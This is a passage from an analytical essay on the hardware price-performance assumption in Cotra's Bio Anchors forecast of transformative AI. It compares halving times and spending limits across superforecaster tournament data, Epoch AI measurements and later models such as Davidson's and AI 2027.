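| Fixed at $1 billion | 17 years | 28 years | 46 years |

If the developer's budget is growing, the developer also pays more for the run when hardware improves slowly. The run costs about $29 billion at the fastest of these rates and $190 billion at the slowest, because higher spending has to make up for the smaller fall in hardware prices.

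A small percentage change in the halving time changes the wait by roughly that percentage multiplied by hardware's share of growth. With *T* = 2.5 and *S* = 2, hardware accounts for 0.4 of the 0.9 doublings a year, or 44%, so a 10% longer halving time lengthens the wait by about 4%, compared with 10% on a fixed budget.

Algorithmic progress further reduces the effect of the halving time. If the computation required also halves every 2.5 years, the waits with a growing budget fall to 7, 9 and 10 years. Errors in the starting price also matter less when spending is growing. Cotra's ninefold correction of 2022 brings a run forward by eight years on a fixed budget, but by only 3.6 years if spending doubles every two years.

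### When spending stops growing

Budgets can't double every two years forever. According to Hadshar, Cotra based her spending forecast on what a company would pay for a transformative model. The largest technology companies each had $50 billion to over $100 billion in cash, and Cotra guessed that they could borrow another 10% to 50% of their market value. She concluded that a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the project by 2040, including about $100 billion on the final training run. Spending that grows from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years doubles every 2.3 years, which she rounded to two.

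She based her limit of 1% of GDP on the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of one year's US GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. Once spending reaches the limit, it grows only as fast as the economy. If the economy grows 3% a year, spending doubles every 23 years.

One per cent of US GDP was $233 billion in 2021. If spending doubles every two years from $1 billion in 2025, it reaches the limit of one per cent of GDP around 2043. After that, if hardware prices halve every 2.5 years, falling prices account for about 90% of the growth in affordable computation.

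This is why the halving time matters much more for very large runs. A run of 10³³ FLOP becomes affordable around 2044, 2055 or 2071 at the three rates in the table. The spread is 27 years, compared with less than six for a run of 10³⁰ FLOP, which developers could afford before spending reached its limit. (Cotra's model slows spending gradually as it approaches the limit, so it would give somewhat later dates.)

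Cotra's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar also eventually stops prices from falling. Hardware would reach it in 2057 with a steady halving time of 1.5 years, about 20 years earlier than at Cotra's rate, but not until after 2100 with a halving time of 4.1 years. Her curve flattens gradually, so the ceiling starts to affect forecasts before these dates.

The ceiling doesn't affect whether a run of 10³⁰ FLOP becomes affordable, since the run would cost $1 million at the ceiling price. On a fixed budget of $1 billion, however, no run above 10³³ FLOP ever becomes affordable. If the budget is 1% of US GDP, which would be about $2.4 trillion in 2100, the largest possible run is about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. Some of Cotra's estimates of the computation required are above that limit, and only algorithmic progress can make those models affordable, however short the halving time.

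### The tournament's hardware forecasts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, provides the best test of how much these inputs matter. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. About 30 of them answered each question relevant to Cotra's model.

The organisers did not ask for a halving time. They asked for the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of a billion FLOP/s on a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar inferred the halving time from the median forecasts for the first and last of these dates:

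*T* = 26 years / log₂(price in 2024 / price in 2050)

The resulting halving time of 4.1 years means the superforecasters expected the price to fall about 80-fold in 26 years. At Cotra's rate, it would fall about 1,350-fold.

Each participant also gave low and high estimates (5th and 95th percentiles). The low prices for 2024 and 2050 imply a halving time of 2.6 years, and the high prices imply 7.5 years. This range is probably too narrow, because it pairs low prices with low prices and high prices with high prices. Using the median price for 2024 with the same low and high prices for 2050 gives halving times of 2.3 to 10 years.

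Hadshar offers two explanations for the gap between 4.1 and 2.5 years. One is that, in the short run, Cotra counted improvements specific to AI, such as 8-bit numbers and cheaper communication within and between chips, which the tournament's question did not cover. Without the sixfold gain she expected from these, her forecast for the 26 years would imply a halving time of about 3.3 years, so they could account for more than half of the difference in doublings. The share may be smaller, since cheaper communication would also lower the price of ordinary processors.

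The long-run forecasts differ mostly over new technology. The superforecasters discussed the same candidates as Cotra, including optical and quantum computing, but gave them less weight. They also mentioned physical limits, scarce materials, a possible war over Taiwan, and the possibility that designers would improve memory instead of arithmetic.

One team considered a catastrophe that would force people back to mechanical calculators or pen and paper, and thought it should affect only the highest price estimates. The slow end of the range may therefore include disasters that most forecasts of hardware progress leave out.

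### How the superforecasters' inputs change the forecast

Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model and kept Cotra's estimates of the computation a transformative model would need. The last three rows of the table give the probability that developers can afford that computation by each date. One end of each range uses all the optimistic estimates, and the other uses all the pessimistic ones.

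| | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters, median | Superforecasters, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Halving time of the price (years) | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 to 7.5 |
| Largest training budget at the start | $1 billion | $35 million | $10 million to $70 million |
| Doubling time of spending (years) | 2.5 | 8.4 | 6.7 to 11.2 |
| Halving time of computation required (years) | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 to 3.4 |
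| Affordable by 2030 | 8% | 3% | 1% to 6% |
| Affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 7% to 32% |
| Affordable by 2100 | 78% | 60% | 31% to 71% |

The superforecasters' starting figures are for 2024 and Cotra's are for 2025. Hadshar uses 2.5 years for Cotra's spending, slightly longer than the two years Cotra gave for the period to 2040.

With the superforecasters' median inputs, Cotra's median date for transformative AI moves from 2050 to about 2090, and her model gives a 35% chance that it arrives by 2070. But when the organisers asked the superforecasters directly for the chance by 2070, their median answer was under 4%. They probably rejected other parts of the model, such as its assumption that enough computation is all a developer needs.

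Much of the drop from 46% to 20% comes from spending. This is clearest from what the two sets of inputs imply for 2050:

- **Hardware.** Cotra's inputs give 4.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar and the superforecasters' give 5.7 × 10¹⁹, a difference of about seven times.
- **Spending.** Cotra's inputs allow a budget of up to about $550 billion, which is 1% of US GDP after growth. The superforecasters' inputs give $300 million, a difference of about 1,800 times.

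Together, these make the affordable run about 13,000 times smaller, or four orders of magnitude. Spending accounts for about four fifths of those four orders of magnitude and hardware for one fifth. The superforecasters' faster algorithmic progress offsets some of this, though their forecast comes from a question about image recognition, a much narrower task. When Hadshar slowed that progress to a halving time of 2.7 years, the results changed little.

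Hardware prices and spending also interact. The next table shows how long it takes for the run of 10³⁰ FLOP to become affordable. Every case starts from Cotra's price of computation.

| Halving time | Cotra's spending ($1 billion, doubling every 2 years) | Superforecasters' spending ($35 million, doubling every 8.4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 12.5 years | 31 years |
| 4.1 years | 15 years | 44 years |

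The tournament's longer halving time adds less than three years to the wait with Cotra's spending forecast, but 13 years with the superforecasters' spending forecast.

### How far to trust the tournament

One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty figures to predict prices. Many participants relied on an outdated Wikipedia article cited in the question and predicted future prices higher than those already available. By 2023, Epoch AI estimated that the best GPUs provided about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, six times the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 and well above the top of their range.

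Discounts explain part of the difference between the superforecasters' starting price and Cotra's. The tournament asked about retail prices at launch, while Cotra's 2022 revision allowed for the discounts that large companies get. But prices two to three times lower would explain only 40% to 65% of the gap, measured in doublings, between 7 × 10¹⁷ and her revised 3.8 × 10¹⁸.

It is hard to know how better data would have changed the halving time. If participants applied a growth rate to an outdated price, their 2024 and 2050 prices are off by the same factor, so the error cancels out and the halving time stays at 4.1 years. If they reached their 2050 prices in some other way, such as by thinking about physical limits, correcting only the starting price would imply less progress by 2050 and a halving time of about seven years.

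The spending forecasts were more clearly wrong. The median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than five months after the tournament closed, and Cottier and colleagues estimate that its training run cost $40 million. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the cost of the most expensive known run had risen roughly tenfold by July 2026. That is about $400 million, which already exceeds the $300 million that the median forecasts imply for 2050.

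Many superforecasters had multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. Some believed that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. They were also forecasting before the release of ChatGPT, which made large investments in AI much easier to foresee.

These failures undermine the 20% figure more than they undermine the 4.1-year halving time, since spending caused most of the difference. Still, the tournament's wider record gives little reason to prefer its halving time to an extrapolated trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review by the organisers, covers the 38 questions with known answers. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of extending current trends. Taking the median of their forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but the median did not beat the rule either.

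The superforecasters also underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, compared with 24.6% for experts in the field. But all of these questions covered only the first few years, and a trend can hold that long and still fail before 2050.

### Where the growth in training computation comes from

Since 2020, the computation used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026. Computation per dollar has therefore grown 1.43-fold a year. That implies a halving time of 1.9 years, close to the 1.7 years in Epoch AI's series of chip purchases.

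Epoch AI estimates that training runs have also become longer, by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. A run that lasts twice as long on the same hardware uses twice as many chip-hours, so the 3.5-fold annual growth in cost already includes the effect of longer runs. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 leaves 2.5-fold annual growth in the value of the hardware that developers use at once.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share |
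|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computation | 1.43× | 0.51 | 22% |
| Longer runs | 1.4× | 0.49 | 21% |
| More money in hardware at once | 2.5× | 1.32 | 57% |
| All training computation | 5× | 2.32 | 100% |

Falling hardware prices thus account for less than a quarter of recent growth in training computation. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, while their hardware costs doubled each year. Performance per dollar therefore grew 1.25-fold a year, which corresponds to a price halving time of 3.1 years. At that rate, cheaper hardware would account for about 14% of the growth.

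Another analysis by Epoch AI breaks down the growth in training compute by physical cause instead of by cost. From 2018 onwards, chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year (27% of the total), the number of chips 1.69-fold (41%), and training time 1.53-fold (33%). The figure for chip speed doesn't measure a fall in price, because faster chips usually cost more. Utilisation also seems to have risen by about 10% a year, but only 22 models had usable data.

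The growth rate of spending is uncertain. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most expensive runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The rate was 3.0 when they excluded models trained on Google's TPUs, whose costs are harder to estimate. They expected the largest publicly announced run to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Poleg's tenfold increase since GPT-4 is only a doubling each year, partly because GPT-4 was itself a record when it came out.

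A company's total spending on computation is a poor substitute for these figures, because much of it pays for running models and for experiments. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on computation grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

The largest single training run can stop growing while total spending rises. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how each of OpenAI's GPT models was about a hundred times larger than the last until GPT-5 broke the pattern in 2025. One of the tournament's teams had already thought developers might build AI systems from separately trained parts, so that total spending rose a good deal while each experiment stayed small.

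### How long money can drive the growth

Longer runs will probably stop contributing first. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting later leaves less time for training but allows the use of better chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the best length for the run is 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, which gives:

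longest worthwhile run = 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

The halving time makes little difference to the length of the longest worthwhile run, which is 7.7 months at a halving time of 1.5 years and 9.5 months at 4.1 years. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training computation would then slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers compensated with more chips.

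Spending would take longer to reach its limit. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated when the most expensive run would cost $233 billion, Cotra's threshold of 1% of US GDP. Extending the trend for all notable models gave 2032. A forecast that allowed for slower growth in spending gave 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062. From a starting cost of about $400 million in July 2026, the most expensive run would reach the threshold in 2031 if costs grew 3.5-fold a year and around the end of 2035 if they doubled every year.

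The table again uses the run of 10³⁰ FLOP and Cotra's starting point in 2025, but assumes that spending grows at the rate Epoch AI currently estimates.

| Spending | *T* = 1.5 years | *T* = 2.5 years | *T* = 4.1 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.5-fold a year without limit | 4.6 years | 5.1 years | 5.5 years |
| Grows 3.5-fold a year up to 1% of US GDP | 4.6 years | 7.4 years | 11.4 years |

Without a limit on spending, the halving time changes the date by less than a year, but the developer would have to spend between $300 billion and nearly $1 trillion on one run. With the limit, spending stops growing after about four and a half years, and the dates for the fastest and slowest rates of price decline are almost seven years apart. Rapid growth in spending today therefore makes the halving time matter less for the next few years but more soon afterwards, because developers reach their budget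 limits earlier.

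## How the assumption compares with what happened after 2020

Hardware prices from 2020 to 2026 are a first test of Cotra's forecast. Her halving time of 2.5 years is near the middle of the measured rates. Her starting level was about three times too low, and her 2022 revision made it about three times too high. Both errors are small compared with her error on algorithmic progress.

### The rate

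Comparing Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, with its GB300, released in 2025, covers most of the period. Bit-operations per dollar rose 3.7-fold, which means the price halved every 2.8 years, but this counts the GB300's extra speed with 4-bit numbers. Using 16-bit numbers on both chips, the gain is only about 2.5-fold and the halving time is 4.1 years. A developer who moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training gained about 4.9-fold, a halving time of 2.3 years, if an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. Cotra had included this move in her engineering estimate. Her rate was therefore about right for developers who switched to 8 bits but too fast for those who did not.

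| Measure | Period | Halving time (years) | Cotra's rate was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average purchase, peak speed weighted by bits | 2023–2025 | 1.7 | too slow |
| Largest training runs, achieved speed | 2020–2026 | 1.9 | too slow |
| A100 at 16 bits to GB300 at 8 bits, purchase price | 2020–2025 | 2.3 | about right |
| A100 to GB300, purchase price, weighted by bits | 2020–2025 | 2.8 | slightly too fast |
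| Leading AI supercomputers, hardware cost | 2019–2025 | 3.1 | too fast |
| V100 to H100, on-demand rent, peak speed | 2020 to October 2025 | 3.2 | too fast |
| A100 to GB300, purchase price, both at 16 bits | 2020–2025 | 4.1 | too fast |
| V100 to H100, on-demand rent, peak speed | 2020 to October 2026 | 4.0–5.1 | much too fast |

The fastest rate comes from Epoch AI's series of chip purchases, which covers only one full change of generation.

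The training-run figure is the only one based on achieved speed, so it includes improvements in utilisation. If utilisation rose by 10% a year, as Epoch AI's small sample suggests, the hardware itself improved about 1.3-fold a year. That is a halving time of 2.6 years, almost exactly what Cotra assumed.

The rental comparison starts from Cotra's reference price of about $1 an hour for a V100. The V100 was three years old in 2020, and the H100 was three years old in October 2025, so the first rental row compares chips at a similar stage. The second row mostly reflects the 2026 shortage.

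### The level

Cotra's original forecast rises from 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020 to 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 and 5.3 × 10¹⁷ in 2026. The revised forecast is 9.4 times higher in every year. The purchase rows below use her original assumptions of one-third utilisation and a two-year working life, with 16-bit numbers. The rental rows assume 40% utilisation.

| Measure | Year | FLOP per dollar | Relative to 2020 forecast | Relative to 2022 revision |
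|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's training run | 2022 | 5–7.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.9–4.3× | 0.3–0.5× |
| H100, bought | 2023 | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 3.0× | 0.3× |
| GB300, bought | 2025 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.2× | 0.3× |
| H100, one-year rental | October 2025 | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.1× | 0.2× |
| H100, completed rentals | October 2026 | 5.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0× | 0.1× |
| B200, rented | November 2026 | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.6× | 0.07× |

The GPT-4 row is probably the best guide, because it is the computation performed (2 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP) divided by Cottier and colleagues' estimate of the full cost, $40 million. The purchase rows count only the price of the chip. Including servers, networks and electricity would roughly halve the computation per dollar in those rows, but many owners keep chips for longer than two years, which would raise it.

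By these measures, the original forecast was too pessimistic until 2025, by about four years of progress at Cotra's rate. The revision overcorrected by assuming that large companies pay a half to a third of the public rental price. In 2026 at least one large company, Google, got no such discount when it agreed to pay SpaceX $11.50 per GPU-hour. By late 2026, anyone renting at market prices got no more computation per dollar than the original forecast had predicted.

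Cotra's forecast of the computation used in the largest training run was more accurate than her forecasts of spending and of computation per dollar, because the errors in those two nearly cancelled. She expected a $1 billion run in 2025 to perform 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. If Grok 4 is also the most expensive known run, at about $400 million, its developer spent less than half of what she expected and got about three times as much computation per dollar.

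### The 2025 review of Davidson's model

In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy extended Cotra's model to include AI systems that speed up AI research. John Crox reviewed Davidson's model in 2025 and replaced its growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander used Crox's review to ask why Cotra's median date of around 2050 now looked too late.

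According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective computation (the computation performed multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. The actual figure combines 3.6-fold growth in physical computation with a threefold improvement in algorithms. The expected figure includes a 1.3-fold improvement in algorithms, which leaves about 2.8-fold growth in physical computation.

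The next table gives the separate factors, with Cotra's inputs in the first column and Epoch AI's estimates in the second.

| Source of growth | Expected, per year | Observed, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardware in use at once | 1.4× from 2025, faster before | 2.5× |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.32× | 1.43× |
| Length of training runs | no change | 1.4× |
| Algorithmic progress | about 1.3× | 3.0× |

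The observed factors multiply to 15-fold growth a year. This is more than Alexander's total because Epoch AI's November 2026 figure for physical computation is fivefold. Crox compared growth of about 12-fold with 2.5-fold in Davidson's original settings. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap between assumed and observed growth in Alexander's figures, but only about half in Crox's, where physical computation also grew much faster than Davidson had assumed.

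Alexander also writes that putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model moves the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any cognitive work people can) to 2030. But in his review, Crox also cut the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he estimated that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The new growth rates alone moved the model's date from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032. Together they moved it to late 2028, so the new growth rates explain only about half of the shift. The 2030 date is Crox's average over three scenarios, which put full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035.

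### Why hardware was close and algorithms were not

Cotra's forecast was accurate partly because she had decades of hardware prices to work from, and partly because five years is only two halvings at her rate, too short a time for a wrong rate to cause a large error. If the true halving time had been 1.7 years, her forecast of computation per dollar in 2025 would have been too low by a factor of 1.9. If it had been 4.1 years, her forecast would have been too high by a factor of 1.7. By comparison, assuming that algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year when they actually improve threefold produces an error of about 65-fold over five years.

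She acknowledged that her evidence on algorithms was thin. In a passage that Alexander reproduces, she wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months.

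Cotra then assumed slower progress than this. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test with a clear score, but not for a transformative model that does not yet exist. Such a model might also need progress on several separate problems, including vision, language and movement. Her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap between 1.3-fold and threefold a year. The rest comes from the image-recognition data, which imply only a 1.7-fold yearly improvement.

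Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements for it. Measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and he argues that progress has been faster at the frontier of AI.

The threefold figure is uncertain. It comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, whose data run from 2012 to 2023 and mostly concern pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included later training stages. It fitted a line through the models that reached a given level of capability with the least computation, and found that the computation required fell 16- to 60-fold a year. This is the rate for matching an existing level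 of capability, which may be easier than reaching a new one. Still, it suggests that Cotra's error was at least as large as Alexander says.

### Does the forecast rest on Moore's law?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model rested mostly on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, building a transformative AI must eventually become affordable by some method, even one as wasteful as simulating the whole evolution of animals. On this view, the report's detailed estimates of how much computation transformative AI requires add little to the conclusion.

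Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth first. He argues that the model is still useful if hardware keeps improving, because it estimates when there will be enough computation. He adds that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption "didn't end up mattering very much."

The record since 2020 supports Alexander. Cheaper hardware accounted for about 22% of the growth in training computation, measured in doublings, and about 13% of the growth in effective computation if algorithms improved threefold a year. Developers would have scaled up greatly even if prices had stayed constant.

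Nostalgebraist's case is stronger for the rest of the century. If hardware prices stayed at Cotra's figure for 2025, a budget of 1% of US GDP in 2100 would buy about 10³⁰ FLOP, six orders of magnitude less than the 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP of the largest run her model allows. She gave a 78% probability to developers being able to afford a transformative model by 2100, and 32 percentage points of that fall after 2050, when spending has reached its limit and most of the expected hardware progress has no identified source.

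The comparison with a meteor also seems too generous. A meteor strike is very unlikely, whereas Cotra herself thought diminishing returns in chip manufacturing were a likely cause of the slowdown before 2018. Six years of prices can't show whether her rate will hold for another fifty years. Alexander's claim that this no longer matters depends on a forecast that AGI will arrive soon.

Nostalgebraist also noted, almost in passing, that without Moore's law, Cotra's results depended on her forecast of algorithmic progress, which she based largely on one paper about image classifiers. He complained that she had spent her time on the wrong inputs. Alexander concedes this point, and the record supports it much more clearly than it supports the point about Moore's law.

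### Rates in newer forecasting models

Davidson's model lets the halving time vary with how much companies spend on hardware research. Open Philanthropy's summary of his report describes effective computation as the product of software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending, as in Cotra's model. For hardware progress, Davidson used semi-endogenous growth models, which economists developed for cases where each further improvement takes more research than the last. In these models, progress slows if research spending stops growing and speeds up if spending surges or AI systems take over some of the research.

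Davidson roughly estimated that FLOP per dollar grew by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year over the previous decade and would grow by 0.2 a year while AI systems go from automating 20% of tasks to all of them. These rates correspond to halving times of 3.0 and 1.5 years. The result is sensitive to assumptions about research, for which there is less data than for prices. In Davidson's original settings, inputs to hardware research grew by only 1% a year, so hardware improved very slowly. Crox raised the growth rate to 14% to match Epoch AI's estimates of recent progress.

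The *Compute Forecast* in AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, does not use prices. It projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s to 100 million by the end of 2027. This combines 1.65-fold annual growth from making more chips with 1.35-fold from making them more efficient. So far the forecast looks slightly low, since Epoch AI's November 2026 figures show 8-bit capacity growing 2.6-fold in a year.

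The efficiency figure measures performance density, or speed per area of silicon. It would imply a price halving time of 2.3 years only if chip cost per square millimetre stayed constant, which is unlikely because wafer and memory prices are rising.

| Model | Hardware assumption | Halving time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | fixed rate, flattening near a ceiling | 2.5 |
| Davidson, 2023 | depends on research spending and automation | 3.0, then 1.5 |
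| Crox's scenarios, 2025 | 1.35-fold a year | 2.3 |
| Epoch AI's limit on run length | 1.35-fold a year | 2.3 |
| AI 2027 | 1.35-fold a year in speed per area | 2.3 at constant cost per area |

The agreement on 1.35-fold is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rates come from Epoch AI. Crox chose the low end of an Epoch AI range that ran up to 1.6-fold (a halving time of 1.5 years). Epoch AI's analysis of run length uses a rate from its own hardware dataset.

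Epoch AI's forecast of how many AI models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP treats price-performance as an uncertain input, along with the length of training runs and the way developers divide computation among models. This is closer to what Hobbhahn wanted from Cotra. However, the forecast's conservative and aggressive scenarios use the same range for price-performance, so the difference between them, about 10 notable models by 2027 versus about 80, comes from other inputs.

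*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents the AI Futures Project's later model as part of the same tradition. It credits Cotra with converting algorithmic progress into an equivalent increase in training computation, and credits Davidson and Epoch AI's GATE model with adding the automation of AI research. It traces such forecasts back to Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted AGI for 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040.
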